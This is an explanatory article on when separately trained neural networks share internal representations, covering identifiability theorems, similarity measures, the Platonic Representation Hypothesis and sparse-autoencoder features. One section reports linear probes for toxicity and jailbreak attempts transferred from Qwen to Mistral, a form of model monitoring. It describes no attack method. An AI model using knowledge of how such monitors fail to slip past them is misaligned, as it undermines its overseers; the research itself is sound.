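No linear map turns A's activations into B's, because A's contain no information about x₂. In B, the distance between two inputs in the hidden layer depends mostly on x₂, which is irrelevant to the task. In C, x₂ affects both units, and the readout cancels its effect.

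Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every solution of such a task. The hidden layer has to preserve the relevant part of the input, but it can encode that part with any matrix of full column rank. It can also encode the irrelevant part in almost any way, provided the readout can cancel the interference. In one example, the network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve this task and also make the items' activations on 16 hidden units form a picture of an elephant when displayed as a grid.

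The elephant is compatible with the linear-head theorem. An invertible linear map can turn any set of 16 linearly independent vectors in 16 dimensions into any other such set, so equivalence up to a linear map doesn't constrain how so few items are arranged. The theorem restricts the arrangement only when there are more inputs than dimensions, because one matrix then has to fit all of them.

Hidden activations vary much less among solutions with small weights. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection. Network A has the minimum sum, 2, while B has a sum of 102 and C has 203. A rotated version of A, with activations (0.6x₁, 0.8x₁) and readout (0.6, 0.8), also has a sum of 2. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, so in these minimum solutions the data and the task fully determine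 how similar any two inputs' activations are.

The same is true of solutions that minimise

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X is the matrix of training inputs. This is the total size of the hidden activations plus the size of the readout weights. In the hierarchy task, these solutions gave more similar activations to items that were closer in the hierarchy. The solutions with the smallest weights reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the arbitrary vectors that encoded the items. The two kinds of solution coincide if the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

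Networks that behave identically can have different activations, and this can mislead a researcher who uses probes. Braun and colleagues simulated networks that drifted at random among the solutions of one task, and fitted a linear decoder to the hidden activations at the start. The decoder's accuracy soon fell, although the networks still solved the task.

### Why noise in the weights matters

Separately trained networks might still have similar activations if some practical advantage favours one kind of solution. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages: good performance on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs and robustness to noise in the weights.

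Performance on new data depends only on the function a network computes, so it doesn't favour any particular hidden activations. Input noise doesn't either, because noise ξ changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, and the product W₂W₁ is the same for all networks that compute the same function. For example, networks A and C both return x₁ plus whatever noise is in x₁. Input noise does favour functions that are insensitive to directions missing from the training data, but each of those functions still allows nearly arbitrary hidden activations.

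Noise in the weights has a different effect. If N₁ and N₂ are random changes to the two matrices, the output becomes

(W₂ + N₂)(W₁ + N₁)x = W₂W₁x + N₂W₁x + W₂N₁x + N₂N₁x

The term N₂W₁x grows with the hidden activations, because each error in a readout weight multiplies an activation. The term W₂N₁x grows with the readout weights. The last term has the same average size in every network of a given shape. Suppose each weight receives independent noise with variance 0.01. At the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 0) in network A and (11, 10) in network C. The variance of the output is about 0.03 in A and 2.25 in C.

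If the noise is suitably scaled for the two matrices, the expected extra loss is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant. The networks most robust to weight noise are therefore exactly those that minimise this sum, and their activations are the same up to rotation or reflection. The proof makes no assumption about how training finds a solution. Braun and colleagues point out that the result fits a common view that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards low-norm solutions.

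The researchers then tested networks with ReLU units, for which no complete formula for the solutions exists. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units, starting from small weights, to recognise handwritten MNIST digits, and images of the same digit produced similar activations. They then optimised the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit unchanged for every training image, though the exact scores may have changed.

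In a stricter test, the researchers changed the activations without changing the outputs at all. They rescaled neurons, duplicated them, or added neurons with random input weights and output weights of zero. All three changes made the network more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication did less harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out. None affected its sensitivity to input noise. A fourth modification, which changed the input weights only in directions that never occur in the training images, made the network more sensitive to input noise but not to weight noise. The results agree with the linear theory, but the researchers built the modified networks by hand, so the tests don't show how often training would produce similar ones.

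Researchers know even less about deeper networks. A change to an early layer's activations need not be linear to leave the network's behavior the same, because the nonlinear layers after it might undo the change. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### When behaviour is only nearly identical

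Even at the final layer, trained networks only approximately agree. Lee and Kondor proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the squared difference between the two networks' score vectors averages at most ε², then some matrix A satisfies

average of ‖h′(x) − Ah(x)‖² ≤ ε² / σ²

where σ is the smallest singular value of W′, the least by which the readout can stretch a vector of length one. If moving the activations by one unit in some direction changes the scores by only 0.01, then scores that agree to within 0.01 still allow the activations to be a whole unit apart in that direction.

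The theorem measures agreement in scores, but researchers more often compare probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with probabilities p and p′, this divergence is the sum of p · log(p/p′) over all outputs, averaged over inputs. It is zero when the models' probabilities agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar activations.

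The proof constructs pairs of models. In the first model, every label's readout row has the same length ρ and its own direction, and the activations for each input lie closest to the row for the correct label. The second model assigns the same directions to different labels and moves the activations to match, so the cluster for cats might lie beside spaceships instead of dogs. With a suitable reassignment, no linear map connects the two sets of activations. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the correct label and the KL divergence between their outputs approaches zero, while the activations stay where they are. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which equals 1 for activations related by an invertible linear map, never rose above 0.001.

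The divergence is so small because it gives very little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.9999 for "cat", 0.00009 for "dog" and 0.00001 for "spaceship", and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, but "dog" scores 2.2 higher than "spaceship" in one model and 2.2 lower in the other, and the activations have to account for those scores. In Nielsen and colleagues' construction, the differences in scores grow in proportion to ρ even as the divergence vanishes, which is why the negative result doesn't contradict Lee and Kondor's theorem.

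Training usually minimises a loss that is just as insensitive to unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if each input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss without having linearly related activations. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on how much the differences between their log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels after rescaling. If this distance is at most ε and some further conditions hold, a measure of dissimilarity between the activations, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of activation dimensions. The guarantee is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768.

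The researchers trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations on CIFAR-10 several times. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they did not behave almost identically, and the stricter distance between them was about 1.55, far too large for the guarantee to apply. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different activations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

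In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 16 to 256 on an artificial task with two-dimensional data, and kept those with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Wider networks were closer to each other by the stricter distance and had more similar activations. This matches Roeder and colleagues' finding for larger networks, but neither result follows from the identifiability theorems.

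### Moving probes from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor also tried to transfer probes between language models from different companies. They used labelled text to train 11 linear probes on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Five of the probes detected toxicity, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaking), harmful content, positive sentiment and text that breaks moderation rules. The other six detected narrower categories of harm. They then ran about 21,000 unlabelled texts through both Qwen and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and fitted a linear map from Mistral's activations to the part of Qwen's activations that the probes use. The 11 probes depend on at most 11 directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space, so the rest of the activations don't have to match.

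Finally, they applied the Qwen probes to Mistral's mapped activations and tested them on new texts. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a randomly initialised, untrained Qwen in place of Mistral. They also trained a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the text.

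| Property | Probe on Qwen | Transferred to Mistral | Transferred to untrained Qwen | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

Transfer succeeded most clearly for sentiment, where the transferred probe did almost as well as the original and much better than a word-frequency classifier. It also nearly matched new Mistral probes, which averaged 0.975 when trained on 500 labelled examples. For jailbreaking and moderation, the word-frequency classifier beat the transferred probe.

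The map also depends on the texts used to fit it. When Lee and Kondor fitted a map to a smaller Qwen model using only film reviews, the sentiment probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.966, but the toxicity probe reached only 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. Fitting the map with conversations from a toxicity dataset raised those two scores to 0.902 and 0.941. The texts need no labels, but they have to contain the kind of material that the probe will classify.

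A successful transfer is weaker evidence of equivalent activations than it may seem. Fitting a linear map to the directions the probes use and then applying a probe amounts to training a linear probe on Mistral to reproduce the Qwen probe's scores. The transfer succeeds if Mistral's activations linearly encode the same property, even if the two models represent everything else differently. Qwen and Mistral also don't behave identically, and the main experiment used activations three-quarters of the way through each model, where the theorem doesn't apply. Lee and Kondor caution that the relation between middle layers may not be affine.

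The results depended heavily on which Qwen layer the probes came from. Probes from layer 7 of 28 had an average AUROC on Mistral between 0.59 and 0.63, whichever of four Mistral layers the activations came from. Probes from Qwen's last layer averaged between 0.90 and 0.93, even on activations from layer 8 of Mistral's 32.

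## How similar are the activations of separately trained networks?

Networks from separate training runs almost never behave identically, so the theorem on identical behaviour doesn't determine how similar their activations are, and researchers have to measure the similarity. They run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each network in a separate table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They can't subtract one table from the other because the neurons don't correspond and the layers may have different widths.

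A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual candidates: differences that come from reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the activations, scaling them all by the same factor, shifting them all by the same vector, or applying any invertible linear map to them.

Canonical correlation, the measure Nielsen and colleagues used, ignores every invertible linear map. One reason to do so is that the next layer's weights can undo such a map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure that ignores all these maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank. A comparison on 1,000 images, for example, could not distinguish a trained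 layer of 1,000 neurons from a random one. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative size of different directions matters, since it affects how networks learn and tends to be similar across training runs. They recommend ignoring only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

### Four ways to compare activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, it calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. It then ranks each network's distances and correlates the two rankings. RSA doesn't require matching neurons between the networks, because it compares distances between the same pairs of inputs.

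Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of inputs, but uses dot products and keeps their sizes. Let X and Y be the two tables after subtracting each neuron's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two networks' lists of dot products. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection Q that best lays one set of activations over the other:

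distance = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Researchers usually centre both tables and scale them to the same total size first. A distance of zero is a perfect match.

Mutual nearest neighbours finds the k inputs closest to each input i in both networks, and calculates the average share that the two lists have in common:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists of neighbours.

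| Measure | Ignores rotation and uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Ignores changes that keep all distances in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA | Yes | No | Yes |
| CKA | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes, after rescaling | No | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | No | Yes |

### How measures can disagree

Suppose two networks each have a layer with a single neuron, and we show them four photographs of cats and four of trucks. The activations for the cats are:

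| | Cat a | Cat b | Cat c | Cat d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The trucks follow the same pattern, with 100 added to every number. CKA is 0.999 and the Procrustes distance is only 0.03, because the gap between cats and trucks dominates both. RSA is 0.86, because it also depends on the order of the smaller distances, which differs between the networks. With k = 1, mutual nearest neighbours scores 0, because cat a is closest to cat b in network A but to cat c in network B, and every other photograph's nearest neighbour also differs.

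CKA can also be low for networks that are the same in most ways that matter. If we copy one neuron many times in a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and divide its output weights among the copies, the network still computes the same function. But the CKA between the old layer and the new one falls towards 0.1 as the number of copies grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplication alone can reduce CKA to zero.

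One way to choose between measures is to check them against behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether each measure gave larger differences to pairs of models whose behaviour differed more. Procrustes distance did well on most of the tasks, but on one, a stress test of numerical reasoning, no measure detected the differences in accuracy.

### Networks trained on the same task

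Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match the corresponding layers of image networks trained from different random starting weights, even when the networks had different widths. Earlier measures failed at this. Wider networks had more similar activations. Networks trained on different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

More data doesn't always bring the activations closer together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent, none of the pairs met the preset standard for agreement in CKA, distances or near neighbours, however much data they had. Each run kept a distortion from its own starting weights, and the readout compensated for it. Pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples if the researchers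 added weight decay, which penalises large weights, or started from small weights. This fits Braun and colleagues' result that solutions with small weights have the same activations up to rotation.

The theory was less reliable for nonlinear image classifiers. Shi, Han and colleagues had predicted that classifiers trained without weight decay would not reliably share near neighbours, but all 96 pairs did when trained on 250,000 images.

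### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the early layers of network f, add a small trainable layer h, and continue with the later layers of network g:

input → f₁ → … → f_k → h → g_{k+1} → … → g_m → output

In stitching, researchers train only the connecting map h, which is usually affine, and measure how well the combined network performs. Since h can undo any invertible linear map, applying such a map to the activations doesn't change the stitching result either.

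Stitching often works well. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, with little loss of performance, and found early layers easier to exchange than later ones. Merullo and colleagues later connected image models to language models with a single linear layer, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. Moschella and colleagues described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, which let them pair an encoder trained on English with a decoder trained on French without a stitching layer.

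However, a trained stitching layer can succeed even if the two networks represent most things differently, because stitching only tests whether both layers contain the information the task needs. The linear networks A and B from the previous section have hidden activations (x₁, 0) and (x₁, 10x₂), and each network's readout works perfectly on the other's activations. Yet if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the hidden layers is only 0.01.

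Classifiers have a similar problem. Once f has separated ten classes, h only has to map each class to activations that the rest of g labels correctly, even if g never produces those activations itself. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that stitching layers that perform well can markedly lower CKA. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also found large disagreements between stitching performance and CKA, using test images constructed to produce the same activations in the front network as the originals.

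Some recent experiments restrict the map between networks, which makes success more informative. Gupta and colleagues showed in 2026 that a rotation or reflection, which cannot stretch or discard any direction, can translate between separately trained models that embed both images and text. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings without paired examples, using the constraint that a vector translated to the other space and back should match the original. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that such experiments use limited settings and do not scale to real collections of images and text.

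### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about the similarity of networks comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text correspond to the shadows.

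"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the activations of 78 image models on 1,000 photographs. It scored each pair of models by mutual nearest neighbours, which is the average fraction of a photograph's 10 nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Models that solved more of a set of 19 visual tasks were more similar to each other than weaker models were.

They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the picture to the image model and the caption to the language model. For each pair of models, they calculated the score for every combination of layers and reported the highest. The activations of better language models were more similar to those of image models, although neither kind had been trained on the other's type of data (apart from CLIP, an image model trained with captions).

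The highest scores were about 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was due to noise or to real differences between the models. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because a high CKA score also requires the similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, to match across models.

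They offer three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one.
- Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. Under some conditions, its best representation satisfies

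f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the dot products.

Real images and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note that it is hard to draw the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a description may not capture what a solar eclipse is like to watch. They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the scores.

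### How width and depth inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many measures give similarity scores that depend on the size of the networks, even when their activations are unrelated. Larger models are usually more capable, so this effect of size can be mistaken for activations converging as models become more capable.

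Take 1,001 inputs and two independent sets of random activations. With k = 10, each input has 1,000 possible neighbours, and a random list of ten contains any one of them with probability 10/1,000. The expected mutual nearest neighbours score is therefore

k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01

whatever the width of the networks.

CKA is based on the cross-covariance between the networks, which has an entry for every pair of neurons, one from each. If both networks have 1,000 independent dimensions with variance 1, there are a million entries. Each has a true value of zero, but in a finite sample its expected square is 1/1,000. The expected squared norm is the sum of these:

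d_x d_y / (n − 1) = 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 1,000

This is not yet a similarity score, because CKA also divides by the size of each network's own covariance. Shi, Han and colleagues give the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

chance CKA = √(r_A r_B) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio r measures how many directions the activations spread over. For random activations in this example, r is about 500 for each network, so unrelated networks have a CKA of about 0.5 by chance. With 8,000 dimensions instead of 1,000, this chance level rises to about 0.89. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level.

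*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had already proposed a debiased version of CKA, but it doesn't address the second problem, depth. Comparing two 12-layer models involves 144 pairs of layers, and comparing two 40-layer models involves 1,600. The highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, even if all the scores are due to chance. In simulations with unrelated activations, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose as they added layers.

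Their correction is a permutation test that works with any measure:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer. Recalculate all the scores and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, 200 in their simulations.
4. Set a threshold t near the 95th percentile of all these highest scores, including the original.
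5. Rescale the original score s so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match stays at one:

calibrated score = max((s − t) / (1 − t), 0)

Calibration can reverse the order of two pairs of models. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a raw score of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.65 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of image and language models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. They measured how closely each score tracked the capability of the language model:

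| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in CKA and Procrustes distance became much weaker, while the trend in nearest neighbours remained. Video models showed the same pattern. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that models place the same inputs close together but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker claim that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement, since models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

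### Which structure do the networks share?

CKA differs from mutual nearest neighbours in covering all pairs of inputs, not only close ones, and in depending on the sizes of similarities, not only on which inputs are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a score meant to separate these two differences. For each network, the inputs are connected by a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the shortest total length. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

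After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance predicts, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. concluded that relations between inputs converge across the whole dataset, not only locally.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the networks. In a fairly strict version, a 1 per cent difference in length cut the weight to about 37 per cent. The calibrated scores fell to 5.8 per cent of their original level for nearest neighbours and 5.5 per cent for trees. Some fall is inevitable under so strict a rule. The trend towards greater agreement in larger models also flattened as the rule became stricter, which is more informative.

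A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned whether the trees show much about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that image and language models shared. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, also overlapped more than chance predicts, but there is no established trend with model size.

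A "local" comparison can also be coarse, because the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent and may include quite different things. Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 but searched larger collections of captioned images. For one image model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. With more photographs available, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. In the larger collections, scores for two image models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

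The score for image and language models stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours, was kept at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute the fall in the score at least partly to the change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a denser collection. They found a similar fall for image and language models, a slower one for pairs of image models, and almost none for language models that differed only in their random seed.

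Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. The agreement between image and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between image models by CKA, and 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. As with the cats and trucks, CKA mostly reflects the few largest differences between inputs, while RSA depends on the order of all the distances. Captions longer than about 250 words did little to close the gap.

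The trend Huh and colleagues found is also weaker in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 models, including recent ones. Agreement with image models levelled off among models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests, although it partly continued to rise with scores on two language-prediction tests from the original study.

Supporters of the hypothesis remain confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and counts Gröger and colleagues' paper as part of that evidence. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

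Shi, Han and colleagues give a more specific reason not to rule out global convergence. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layer whose activations spread over the most directions. One such layer in a larger model raises the threshold for the whole model, even if the real agreement is in a different layer and has improved. In the LLaMA family, calibrating the highest score over all layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared middle layers with middle layers, or last with last, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four model families.

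The evidence from single families is fragile, since two of the four contained only three sizes of model and the results depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had cut off unusually large values before measuring agreement. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, larger models agreed more with image models when Shi, Han and colleagues also cut off these values, and less when they did not. Both CKA and nearest neighbours showed this pattern.

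## Do patterns in the activations match human concepts?

A high similarity score between two networks doesn't tell us what their activations mean. To interpret activations, researchers attach labels such as "French text" or "living rooms" to particular patterns, usually the direction of a probe or one feature in an SAE's dictionary. Anyone who attaches such a label makes several claims at once, and each needs its own test:

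- Detection: the pattern is present when the concept is.
- Specificity: the pattern responds to little else.
- Control: changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour as the concept predicts.
- Reproducibility: the same pattern turns up when someone repeats the analysis.

A pattern can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### Detection and specificity

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined an SAE feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B that detects mentions of living rooms. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase. A detection test shows only how a feature behaves on the kind of data tested. The label "living rooms" was too broad for this feature, which responds mainly to two English words.

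A pattern can also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Another feature separated ChatGPT's text from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT passages tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. A third feature identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78, but it responded to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation.

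Researchers usually measure specificity by precision, the share of a pattern's activations on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the pattern. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses both to label SAE features, because a feature that scores high on only one is probably too narrow or too broad for the concept. For example, a baseball feature has high precision but low recall as a detector of sport.

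High precision is hard to achieve for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 per cent of passages, and a feature activates on 99 per cent of those and on 1 per cent of the others. Its AUROC is about 0.99, yet half of its activations are on passages without the concept. The choice of negative examples matters too. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, includes negative examples that use a related word in a different sense, much as one might test a feature for river banks on text about lending.

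Most automatic methods for scoring SAE features start with a language model that reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. This test is fairly easy because the passages that don't activate the feature are often random, so the description rarely has to distinguish the concept from close alternatives. A good score means that the description predicts the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them.

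### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

One of the linear networks discussed earlier has hidden activations (x₁, 10x₂) and returns x₁. A probe on its second unit recovers x₂ perfectly, but the output does not depend on x₂. A probe shows that information is available at a layer, but later layers may ignore it.

Even when the network does use a concept, the direction that best detects it may be the wrong one to change. Suppose a layer encodes a concept s and an unrelated quantity n as

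h = (s + n, n)

The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly s. But adding the probe's own direction to the activations raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. Raising s by 1 without changing n requires adding (1, 0). For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen take an SAE feature's direction from the decoder, which writes activations, rather than from the encoder, which detects patterns in them.

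Wu and colleagues tested detection and control separately. To steer a model, they added a multiple of a direction to its activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then judged whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2, and is 0 if any of the three parts is 0. These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

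| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on text without a concept from the average on text with it. ReFT-r1 trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model towards it. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method but barely steered the model. Its poor steering doesn't mean that the models ignore the concepts, since ReFT-r1 steered towards the same ones from the same layers. A detector that used word counts and no activations also came close to the best methods at detecting concepts.

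The concepts in this benchmark were automatic labels of SAE features, so the SAE had a designated feature for each one. Those features still detected their concepts poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the features instead raised the average to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The higher AUROC suggests that many of the automatic labels were wrong or imprecise.

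### Features that respond and features that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the features useful for detecting a concept are often different from those useful for steering the model. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to list the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most-activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much increasing the feature's activation raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

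Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores typically occurred in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. For example, a feature in layer 8 of one model activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately had no recognisable effect, while turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model describe a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

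The "primary" feature fails the control test if its label means "write about primary things", but not if it means "the last word was 'primary'", because "school" is then a reasonable continuation. Researchers therefore have to state the expected effect before they intervene.

Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and repeated the AxBench steering test. At two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the average SAE scores were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. The filter explains only part of this gain, since the unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the new set-up. The filtered average also appears to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter.

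Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their posts with topics, and matched SAE features to tags by precision and recall. On several forums, steering with the selected features worked about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices, but prompting still worked better. To their surprise, skipping the step that selected features by output score made little difference, so features that detected a topic well often steered towards it too.

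This result is compatible with Arad and colleagues' finding because a post's topic is a broader property than the presence of certain tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so they showed that some features in an SAE pass both tests, not that a typical feature does.

Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the network ordinarily uses that direction to produce the behaviour, since the intervention may push activations far outside their usual range. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage".

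### Feature splitting

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. With a larger dictionary trained on the same activations, several specific features may replace one general feature, which is called feature splitting. For example, features for poodles, terriers and other breeds might replace a single feature for dogs. Each specific feature may be precise, but none detects every dog.

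Absorption is a related problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an example from earlier work, in which a feature for words that start with L can fail to activate on "lion" because there is also a feature for "lion". The training objective can cause this. Suppose the network encodes "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, l and a, so that its activation vector on "lion" is l + a. There are two ways to reconstruct this vector:

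| Dictionary | Features active on "lion" | Sum of their strengths |
|---|---|---|
| l and a | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| l and (l + a)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but an SAE that penalises activity favours the second. Its "starts with L" feature then does not activate on "lion", even though the network encodes the first letter. An inactive SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

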